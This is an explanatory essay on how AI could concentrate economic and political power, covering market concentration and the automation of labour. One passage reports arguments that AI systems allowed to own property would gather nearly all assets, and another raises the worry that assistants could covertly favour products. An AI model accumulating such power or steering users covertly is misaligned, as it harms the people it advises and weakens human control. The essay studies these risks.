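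But this is a weak argument for monopoly, because the race to become the single developer could encourage the risks that a monopoly is supposed to remove, as 80,000 Hours notes. Governments could instead permit specific joint safety work, or require independent audits of AI systems, which would help against both hidden flaws and hidden loyalties to a company's owners.

Closer government supervision has a similar problem, because it might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. If an agency could inspect any leading model and shut it down, a president could use that power to punish a company for criticizing the government. 80,000 Hours suggests also giving legislatures and independent auditors access to the best AI, so that no one part of government has it to itself.

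### Captured and outpaced regulators

The most common reply to the regulatory view is that companies can take over their regulators, which is called *regulatory capture*. Dickinson uses this as an argument against new AI laws. A rule that protects Google from competition may be worth billions to Google and cost each customer a few dollars, so Google will lobby harder than its customers. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules intended to restrain them.

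But capture is also a problem for the old laws Dickinson prefers. Large companies can lobby a competition authority about how it applies a statute from 1890 as easily as about a new one. General rules also change without new legislation. In Kurz's history, American competition law became much weaker after Director and Bork persuaded judges to read it differently. Doing less may therefore avoid a badly designed licensing system but still leave dominant firms with rules that suit them. Capture is a better reason for simple rules, open records and several enforcers than for having no AI policy.

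A more worrying reply is that AI could weaken the regulators. Barak thinks a "permanent underclass" could not last in a democracy, because voters would demand a remedy, but he is less confident that democracy will remain intact. He writes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, and so may be unable to restrain it. Laws meant to limit government surveillance were also not written for machines that could identify people in anonymous data or make important decisions about millions of them. 80,000 Hours adds that companies could use AI to lobby each legislator individually, perhaps with an offer of help in the next election, though it says nobody yet knows how well this would work.

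*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and says faith in the legal regulation of AI is misplaced. It argues that concepts such as intention and causation fit autonomous systems badly, and that powerful people can use AI to extend the impunity they already have. The problem with causation is real, but the conclusion is too sweeping. American courts decide AI cases under old statutes, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automated deactivations.

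Barak also thinks AI could make regulators stronger. A company can hide evidence from human investigators by burying it in a million documents, but this would work less well against AI. An AI auditor could also examine secret files and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. He therefore wants oversight bodies, journalists and the public to have strong models of their own. If only a few companies can supply these models, a competition authority may have to rely on one from the company it is investigating.

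## Do AI markets tend towards monopoly?

Forecasts of how many companies will supply the best models have already been wrong at least once. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall in *Concentrating Intelligence* that their first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI had most of the sales and its GPT-4 had a significant technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce. They still saw a tendency towards concentration because the costs of making AI favour large firms.

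### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopolist with the whole market scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

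American authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so 3,000 is well inside that range. Operating in such a market is legal, but merging is harder. If the two smallest firms merged, the sum of their squared shares would rise from 500 (400 + 100) to 900, and the index would rise to 3,400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, though the companies can try to rebut this.

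The index measures concentration, not market power. A firm may have a large share because its product is better. The score also depends on where the analyst draws the market's boundary. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper that applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, cites research which found that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally.

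### Costs that favour large firms

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train. A developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger developer can therefore charge less and still make money. The same model can also check code, edit reports and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the cost over many industries.

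Many industries have economies of scale without a monopoly, but AI is unusual in how fast the cost of training has grown. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that such spending had been roughly tripling every year. At that rate, training a single model would cost about $350 billion in 2030. They warn against simple extrapolation, since no industry can grow faster than the economy forever.

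The number of developers that can survive depends on whether revenue keeps up with the cost of new models. Let *R* be what customers pay each year above the cost of serving them, and *F* what each leading developer must spend each year on new models. At most *R*/*F* developers can break even. If *R* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, six can break even. If *R* then doubles every year while *F* triples, only four can after one year and two after two years. If revenue grows faster than costs, the number rises. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster. RAND, a research organisation, was more definite. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it considered in 2024 that the market had relevant characteristics of a *natural monopoly*, a market that a single firm can serve more cheaply than several.

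Challengers don't always have to spend as much as the leader, though the calculation assumes they do. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose January 2025 model was allegedly as capable as GPT-4 for a tenth of the training cost. Developers also try to train their models on the output of better ones. Some challengers can afford to match the leader's spending, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding.

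Money alone may not let a newcomer catch up if chips and electricity are scarce. A new American power station typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, so a company that secured its supply early has an advantage that a richer latecomer cannot buy quickly. Skilled staff are also scarce, and they prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power. Newcomers often have to pay extra to hire them away from the market leaders. These shortages could ease as chipmakers and utilities expand, so they are better evidence of a head start than of a permanent monopoly.

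### Data from users

Search engines improved with use because users' behaviour helped them to rank results, and better results attracted more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argued in 2023 that such a loop can make a leader hard to dislodge even if a rival has a better product. In *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025), they discuss the risk that this kind of loop could tip the market for general AI models towards one firm.

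The loop seems weaker in AI so far. Asoni and colleagues note that conversations are much more complicated than searches, so it is harder to design a system that learns from them automatically. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data has not been the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that a lagging firm can benefit more from new data than the leader does if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. For example, a firm with one million conversations may learn a lot from another million, but a firm with 100 million probably won't.

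*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues that public datasets favoured competition in the early years, but that greater reliance on human feedback and *synthetic data* (data generated by AI systems) pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. The argument is more convincing for feedback than for synthetic data. A developer needs customers to get feedback but only computing power to produce synthetic data, so a rich company with few customers could still compete.

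A new developer may have to pay for training text that its older rivals already have. The first developers gathered much of theirs from a fairly open web, but by 2024 some 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power comes increasingly from shaping who can generate and obtain data in future, and less from owning a large stock of it.

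Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) replies that data can be valuable without being essential to competitors. In its example, a legal AI product may depend less on a huge general collection of text than on statutes, cases, a firm's own documents and expert feedback. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's data could shut everyone else out of every market. But a newcomer can get statutes from public sources much more easily than it can get lawyers' feedback, which mostly goes to companies that already have lawyers as customers.

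### The cost of leaving

Even a customer who prefers another company's model may not switch. A hospital that has spent a year adapting one model to its records would have to repeat some of the work, and a person whose chatbot remembers her projects would have to explain them again. How much this matters depends on what customers can take with them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which an established developer finds it harder to keep a business customer that can carry its experience over to another developer's model.

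Many organisations seem to avoid depending on one supplier. Asoni and colleagues surveyed people at organisations in several industries in May 2025. Of the 281 who answered a question about how many underlying AI models their organisation used, 80% said more than one and 38% said at least four. Of the 171 who answered a similar question about cloud services, only 47% said their organisation used more than one provider.

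The survey can't show what is typical, because only 0.5% of the people on the Harvard mailing list responded, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than most. Three of the four economists have also advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on AI competition cases. A company that uses several models may still not be free to leave one of them, since it might use that one for nearly all its work and only occasionally try three others. The difference between the percentages for models and cloud services is more informative than either percentage alone, since both come from the same group of people. It suggests that customers find cloud services harder to combine or leave.

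Software could make switching easier still. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose "routers" that send each question to whichever of thousands of models is likely to answer it best. A small developer with an excellent medical model could then get medical questions without having to attract users to its own app. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which develops routers. A popular router could itself become a powerful intermediary, because it would decide which developers got the business.

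### Owning several layers

Vertical integration can lower prices. If a chipmaker and a model developer both have market power, each adds a markup, and customers pay both. A company that owned both businesses could make more profit by charging less, because it would sell more. But it could also refuse to sell chips to rival developers, or make them wait. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI while building competing models. OpenAI has since reduced that dependence by adding other cloud suppliers.

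Asoni and colleagues counted 88 acquisitions of AI businesses by Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia between 2015 and 2025, compared with 102 by all the other chip, computing and model companies they examined. Most of the acquisitions were vertical, and the targets were mainly application makers. The count may leave out deals with much the same effect as a takeover. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

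Integration can increase competition in the layer that a company enters. Nvidia has supported new cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while those three have designed their own chips to need fewer of Nvidia's. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all become more powerful, but each also becomes less dependent on the others. The risk is greater for a small firm that has to buy from one of them and has no business of its own to expand from.

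### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and so extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra identify this as a force that search engines and social networks did not have, and think it could eventually produce a large monopoly, provided that further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that such a loop may have begun, but they don't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

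The loop could widen the gap in capability between two developers even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose two developers have the same staff, chips and methods, but one is four months behind. If each developer's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, the follower will repeat the leader's progress and stay four months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the follower has about 79% of the leader's capability. If progress then speeds up until capability doubles every two months, the follower has only 25%.

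In practice the lag could shrink or grow. The follower can hire the leader's staff and learn from its products, while the leader can use its higher income to buy more chips. Developers once published most of their findings, but Korinek and Vipra note that competition has largely ended this, which makes it harder to catch up. Leaders have been overtaken before. Google owned the research company DeepMind, ran a large cloud business and helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI overtook it. That happened before AI could do much research, so it is only weak evidence that a leader whose AI can do research would be overtaken.

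### Where the concentration is now

*Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, suggests that how concentrated each part of the industry is depends on whether firms can keep control of the knowledge they produce and whether newcomers need specialised infrastructure that established firms can ration. Knowledge about models seems to spread quickly, but advanced chip factories are much harder to copy.

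Akimitsu's figures fit this pattern. The index for AI accelerators (the chips that train and run models) is a minimum calculated from the leading firm's share.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by use on one platform | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
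| AI accelerators | 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but its largest customers are trying to replace some of those chips with their own. Even if they succeed, designers of advanced chips will still need factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips.

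A monopolist can harm buyers of an input by raising the price or cutting off supply. If an input makes up 30% of a product's cost, a 10% increase in the input's price raises the product's cost by 3%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter, but a manufacturer without any gallium might have to stop work. China produces about 99% of the world's basic gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Accelerators, by contrast, are a large part of the cost of AI, so both Nvidia's prices and its willingness to sell matter.

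Akimitsu concludes that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. That is broadly right for ASML and gallium but not for Nvidia, an American company whose purchase of a software start-up the US Department of Justice was investigating in 2024. The finding also complicates the structural-harm argument, because some of the strongest monopolies in AI belong to companies that don't sell AI to the public, and governments control others through export licences.

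The cloud index is 1,410, which is below the American threshold, but it leaves out the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft alone had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Such an investor may profit from a developer's success even when customers leave the investor's own AI products for the developer's.

The cost of competing with the largest companies is also rising quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Few companies could match even a tenth of that. This spending shows that the four are competing hard with each other, but it also means a new rival would probably have to rent computing power from one of them.

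**Models.** The strongest evidence of competition is at this layer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Customers may hardly notice which company is ahead. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 37 points more than Google's on a popular ranking in which users compare two answers without a fixed test. On the ranking's formula,

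*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 55%,

users would prefer OpenAI's answer only slightly more often than Google's. Products this similar tend to compete on price, and OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, while also improving them.

None of this rules out a future monopoly. The lead can change hands 17 times among the same three or four companies. Prices also fall when a monopolist's costs fall, so a price cut is evidence of competition only if the profit margin stays small. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which suggests that margins were small. But a developer that never recovers its training costs needs investors to keep paying for them. Many digital platforms had similar losses for years before one or a few survivors began to make monopoly profits.

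The low index for models also needs caution because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. It mainly covers people who find switching easy, and it excludes use of ChatGPT's own app. Market shares by spending were very different at the end of 2023, when OpenAI had 39%, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the index to 4,810. These shares are old, and OpenAI's rivals have improved a great deal since, but the figures show how much the index depends on what the analyst counts.

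Open-weight models also limit what the leading developers can charge. Epoch estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models are enough to spread power, because the leading models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from open ones. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that open-source development may be an imperfect substitute for other forms of competition.

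The supply of open models also depends on companies that have their own reasons to give them away. Meta released its Llama models for free partly because it made its money from advertising and had started late. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, so a decision by the Chinese or US government could remove much of the competition from open models.

Control over how people find open models has changed too. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's earlier investors included Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel. Nvidia has good reason to keep its promise, because people who run open models need chips. But it could favour models that work best on its own chips, and users would find this harder to notice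 than if it closed the site. Users could copy the models to another site, though rebuilding the community around them would take longer.

**Applications.** This layer has the most companies. Asoni and colleagues counted about 1,600, compared with about 85 model developers and five chip manufacturers. But many application companies depend on a model from a supplier that may also be a competitor.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the AI code editor's access to its models, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, about eleven weeks later. SpaceX's AI business makes Grok, a rival to OpenAI's models, and few people would expect a company to help a competitor indefinitely. Cursor can use other developers' models, so competition among them gives it some protection, but a small firm that had built its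 product around one model might not survive losing access to it. OpenAI also acted openly and gave notice, whereas *The Inference Bottleneck* describes a subtle worsening of terms.

Ordinary users may also find it hardest to switch providers at the application level. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that application markets are the most likely to tip towards monopoly, particularly on mobile phones, where a company can build its model into the operating system. If a phone's built-in assistant could read messages and book appointments while rival assistants could not, many users would choose it even if its answers were worse.

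### Would a few rivals be enough?

The evidence suggests that a single monopolist in AI models is unlikely in the near future. Competition among three to five companies seems more plausible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that five companies already control the leading models and that this concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the rise of xAI and DeepSeek. Schrepel and Pentland (2025) are more careful in *Competition between AI foundation models*. They see strong competition now but a risk that a handful of companies will entrench themselves later.

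Three to five companies would be few by the standards of competition law. Five equal companies have an index of 2,000 and three have 3,333, both above the American threshold. Customers would still be much better off than with one supplier, because any company that raised its prices or worsened its product could lose business to the others. An employee who objected to one company's conduct could also find similar work at another.

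Having alternatives doesn't always protect customers. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) describes research in which Amazon shoppers tended to click on the first products they saw, even after Amazon had given those places to advertisers. The most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive than the best ordinary results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures. Amazon says the research misrepresents limited data. Shoppers could have gone elsewhere, but they trusted the rankings and had no easy way to see that the results had become worse. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice may find it even harder to notice when it favours a particular product.

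Competition does even less to limit political power. Five companies can compete for customers and still agree that they want lower taxes, more electricity and weaker rules. Five companies can also organise a lobbying campaign more easily than 500 can, because each gains more from success and can see whether the others are contributing. Shared suppliers and investors give them more interests in common, although their rivalry can be hostile. In 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its competitors.

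The people with the most to lose may not be customers. Several developers may compete to sell an employer cheaper and more accurate software for screening job applicants, but a developer that offered applicants a full explanation of every rejection might lose the sale to a developer that didn't.

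## If machines do the work, does ownership decide incomes?

Competition between AI companies would keep prices down but not protect jobs, since employers tend to buy more machines when machines get cheaper. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the December 2025 essay that Ben Thompson criticised, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, incomes will depend almost wholly on what people own. They do not forecast when machines will reach that point.

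Trammell and Patel's title refers to the French economist Thomas Piketty. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), he argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

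### Hammers and hands

A carpenter gains little from a third hammer. If owners keep buying hammers and the number of carpenters stays the same, each hammer earns less and each carpenter can ask for more. Economists call capital and labour complements in this case. Wealthy people who save and invest then lower the return on their own wealth and raise wages, so the accumulation of wealth limits itself.

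Piketty's theory depends on extra machines keeping most of their value because they can do workers' jobs. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to doubt that this was true in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be a strange coincidence if machines could easily replace people. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

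Piketty's evidence on this point came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was unusually scarce and its share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel offer other explanations for the dip, such as heavy regulation of capital in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reversed once he left out housing and allowed properly for depreciation and changing prices.

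### A worked example

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can switch between machines and workers. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machinery, and firms respond by using about 20% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Economists often use a production function in which this number stays constant:

*Y* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

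Here *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour, *a* the weight on capital and *σ* the elasticity. If every machine and worker earns what the last one adds to output, as under perfect competition, capital's share of income is

*aK*^*ρ* / [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*].

Suppose *a* is 0.4, labour stays at 1 and capital grows from 1 to 100. At the start, output is 1, of which owners receive 0.4 and workers 0.6. The outcome depends heavily on the elasticity:

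| Elasticity | Output at the end | Capital's share | Wage, compared with the start | Owners' total income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 2.7 times | down 97% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21.2 | 87% | 4.6 times | 46 times |

If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, the owners of the machines receive almost no income from them. If the elasticity is 2, owners receive nearly all income, yet the wage still grows 4.6-fold because workers have so many machines to work with. Workers are then better off, but they earn a much smaller share of total income and matter much less as taxpayers.

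### When a machine can do the whole job

Wages rise in all three cases because machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. If machines can do exactly the same work, the elasticity is infinite and the formula becomes *Y* = 0.4*K* + 0.6*L*. One worker does as much as one and a half machines, so no employer will pay her more than it costs to rent that many. When capital grows from 1 to 100, the wage stays at 0.6 and capital's share rises to 98.5%. If a better design then halves the cost of a machine that does her job, her maximum wage halves too.

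However, the rent on a machine depends on what else it could do. Suppose an AI system can draft contracts but would earn more designing drugs. A law firm has to outbid the drug companies to use it, so a human lawyer can charge up to that price. This principle, called comparative advantage, is one reason Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), thinks wages might well rise after machines can do everything people can, although he also thinks they might fall to zero.

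Comparative advantage protects a decent wage only while machines are scarce relative to the valuable work they could do. Some sign of this scarcity appeared in June 2026, when Patel remarked on a podcast that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had since come out. Smarter models had made an hour of computing more valuable. But they also get more work out of that hour, so the cost of a given task can fall even while the chip's rent rises.

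### Who owns the machines

Labour is spread fairly evenly because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, everyone has one brain. But people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

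Some kinds of wealth would earn more than others, though. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of wealth is property, typically all or part of a home, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares would probably do much better, but the richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. That distribution has a Gini coefficient of about 0.9.

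Small differences in returns would then widen the wealth gap. Suppose one family has $10 million and earns 5% a year, another has $1 million and earns 4%, and both reinvest everything. After a century the richer family has about $1.3 billion and the other about $50 million. The richer family's wealth has grown from 10 times the other's to about 26 times, although the poorer family is 50 times richer than it was. With returns of 50% and 40%, which might be possible in an economy of self-replicating factories, the gap would widen by the same amount in only 14 years.

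Larger investors can get higher returns because they can afford better advice and can invest in private companies. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today many of the biggest new fortunes still go to founders and early staff rather than heirs. Trammell and Patel expect this source of turnover among the rich to disappear once AI systems start the companies, because people who are already rich would own those systems.

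This part of the argument is less certain than the arithmetic. AI could give everyone good investment advice, and by June 2026 Trammell seemed fairly unworried about the problem. He said in the podcast that private companies made up well under a fifth of the value of sizeable American companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon.

Ownership would also affect income gaps between countries. Over the past 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by bringing in machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries lose this advantage, and their incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Natural resources would make up for this in only a few of them, since resource owners receive about 5% of world income. Trammell advises countries outside the AI supply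 chain to start buying shares in it soon, and to train people to use AI in case full automation takes a long time.

### How far capital's share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines much better substitutes for workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he objects to the inference that a rising capital share will reach nearly 100%. Owners add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He puts that reward at 3% to 5% a year. AI hardware loses value quickly because something better soon replaces it, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% a year, however many machines there already were.

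The worked example shows how much depends on this hurdle. At an elasticity of 2, and if a unit of output can become a unit of capital, the yearly return on one more machine is

0.16 + 0.24/√*K*.

The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 16%. If owners need a return of only 10%, they never stop adding capital, and its share of income approaches 100%. If they need 20%, they stop at 36 units, when capital's share is 80%. If they need 33%, they stop at about 2 units, when its share is about 48%.

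A hurdle of 33% seems too high for a whole economy, since power stations and buildings lose value far more slowly than chips. Old chips also lose value because new ones are better, which makes new investment more attractive. Albrecht accepts that progress can both encourage and discourage investment, and doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. He is still right that automation doesn't guarantee that capital takes all the income. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) likewise finds that this happens only under a particular condition, even if machines eventually take over every task. The structural-harm argument doesn't depend on that outcome, however, since a country in which owners received 80% of income would already be very different from any rich democracy today.

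The day after Albrecht's essay appeared, Trammell and Patel added a note explaining that they use "full automation" to mean a world in which production doesn't require labour. They wrote that people might still work in such a world, and might even earn very high wages.

### Would people still pay for people?

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks demand for human work could keep labour's share of income substantial. Thompson had made a similar case mostly from intuition. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas adds evidence from research on why spending and jobs move between sectors, as they did when Americans left farming. According to that research, over three quarters of such shifts come from people getting richer, and only about a quarter from changes in relative prices.

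Imas expects richer people to spend more in what he calls the *relational sector*, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is paying for. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In an experiment with art prints, people paid 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for one made with AI. Imas thinks buyers see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller tells them.

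Trammell agrees that this could happen in theory, and his Forethought essay gives a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

A consumer buys machine-made goods, *K*, and human services, *L*. The goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and the services only one, so she has no strong preference for human services. But she eventually has enough machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to her. Labour's share of spending therefore rises as these goods become more abundant. With *L* fixed at 1, it is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

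He doubts that the real economy will behave like this, because the formula assumes that nobody invents new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but inventors came up with cars and telephones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only about 1.1% of the American economy. Human services also take up time, so people might decline even a free concert ticket if they would rather spend the evening on whatever entertainment AI has made possible.

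Trammell's example of singers is too narrow. Imas also counts education, care and hospitality among the relational sectors, which he says employ nearly 50 million Americans. But schools and hospitals employ people mainly because machines can't yet do the work, so we can't infer from that number how many they would employ if machines could. Nobody knows how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were just as good, and a taste for unique art prints is weak evidence about nursing. Imas himself says the necessary data don't exist, and he wants researchers to ask customers what they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service.

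The best historical evidence slightly favours Trammell. Both men cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. But he also found that labour's share of national income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology made capital more useful. So technology can outweigh the taste for human work, but his findings are little guide to where labour's share would stop falling, because people were still necessary almost everywhere in the period he studied. Imas, who claims less than Thompson did, accepts that labour's share may shrink and argues only that it won't shrink to nothing.

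### Whose property, and for how long?

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. Like Thompson, he objects to their unstated premises, above all that governments will respect private property forever and on any scale, and that the owners will be human. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, they will invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, and that if it doesn't, they will find it hard to do business. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues similarly that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, which AI systems would understand sooner than human investors. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to autonomous machines.

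This is a strong objection to forecasts about who will own the galaxies, which some participants in the debate discuss seriously. It is weaker against a forecast for the next 30 years, which only requires property law to last that long. Trammell and Patel also never claim that extreme inequality is certain. They describe what would happen without redistribution. Mowshowitz himself expects massive redistribution if voters remain in control.

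He is also less worried than Patel about inequality itself. He would not mind somebody else owning a galaxy if everyone had a thousand times what they have now and the political system was stable. But he agrees that people are often right to fear great wealth because it brings power, and the structural-harm argument is mainly about that power.

Trammell and Patel think voters could remain in control even if their labour lost its value. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that new technology may make more people capable of destruction. If ordinary people could cause enough disruption, the rich would have to let them share in decisions. Kulveit replied that a self-interested state would see a population able to do such damage as a liability to be reduced, and that biological weapons threaten people far more than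 a state that runs on machines. His reply seems stronger, because a government that feared its citizens' weapons would have good reason to watch and disarm them, and AI could help it do so.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive and preferably worldwide tax on capital. They think automation makes redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Wages would also be a poor thing to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, reports Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a government could raise from labour, as a share of national income:

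(1 − *α*) / [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

*α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* is an elasticity that governs how the taxable labour base responds. If *ε* is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of national income when labour's share is 60% to 11.5% when it is 13%, as in the worked example.

Owners can avoid a tax on capital by investing elsewhere. They can leave existing factories where they are and build the next ones abroad. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor redirects new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the other country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and after one year if it earns 100%. Tax havens stay small today because they have few workers, but in an automated economy a haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to penalise it.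 Trammell and Patel therefore want an international agreement, though they admit it will be harder to reach than it is now. They hope AI will help governments monitor one another, but they call that hope "tenuous".

Albrecht argues that even a perfectly enforced worldwide tax could hurt workers, because savers can respond by saving less. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, suppose owners need a return of 20% a year: 15% to cover depreciation and 5% to compensate them for waiting. If their income after depreciation is taxed at 25%, a machine has to earn 21.7% to leave them with the same 5%. Owners let the stock of machines shrink from 36 units to about 18, and the wage falls from 1.8 to about 1.4. Even if workers received all of the tax revenue, about 0.3, they would be about 7% worse off than without the tax.

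The objection weakens as labour's share approaches zero. If owners needed a return of only 10%, including 5% to cover lost value, the same tax would raise the return they needed to 11.7%, still below the 16% that machines would always earn. Capital would keep accumulating, but more slowly, and in time people could receive far more from the tax than they lost in wages. Albrecht also assumes that savers care only about their return after tax. Patel points out that some very rich people seem to want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. They might keep investing at a lower return, in which case more of the tax would fall on them. Albrecht therefore gives a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people still live on wages, but a much weaker reason to leave it untaxed afterwards.

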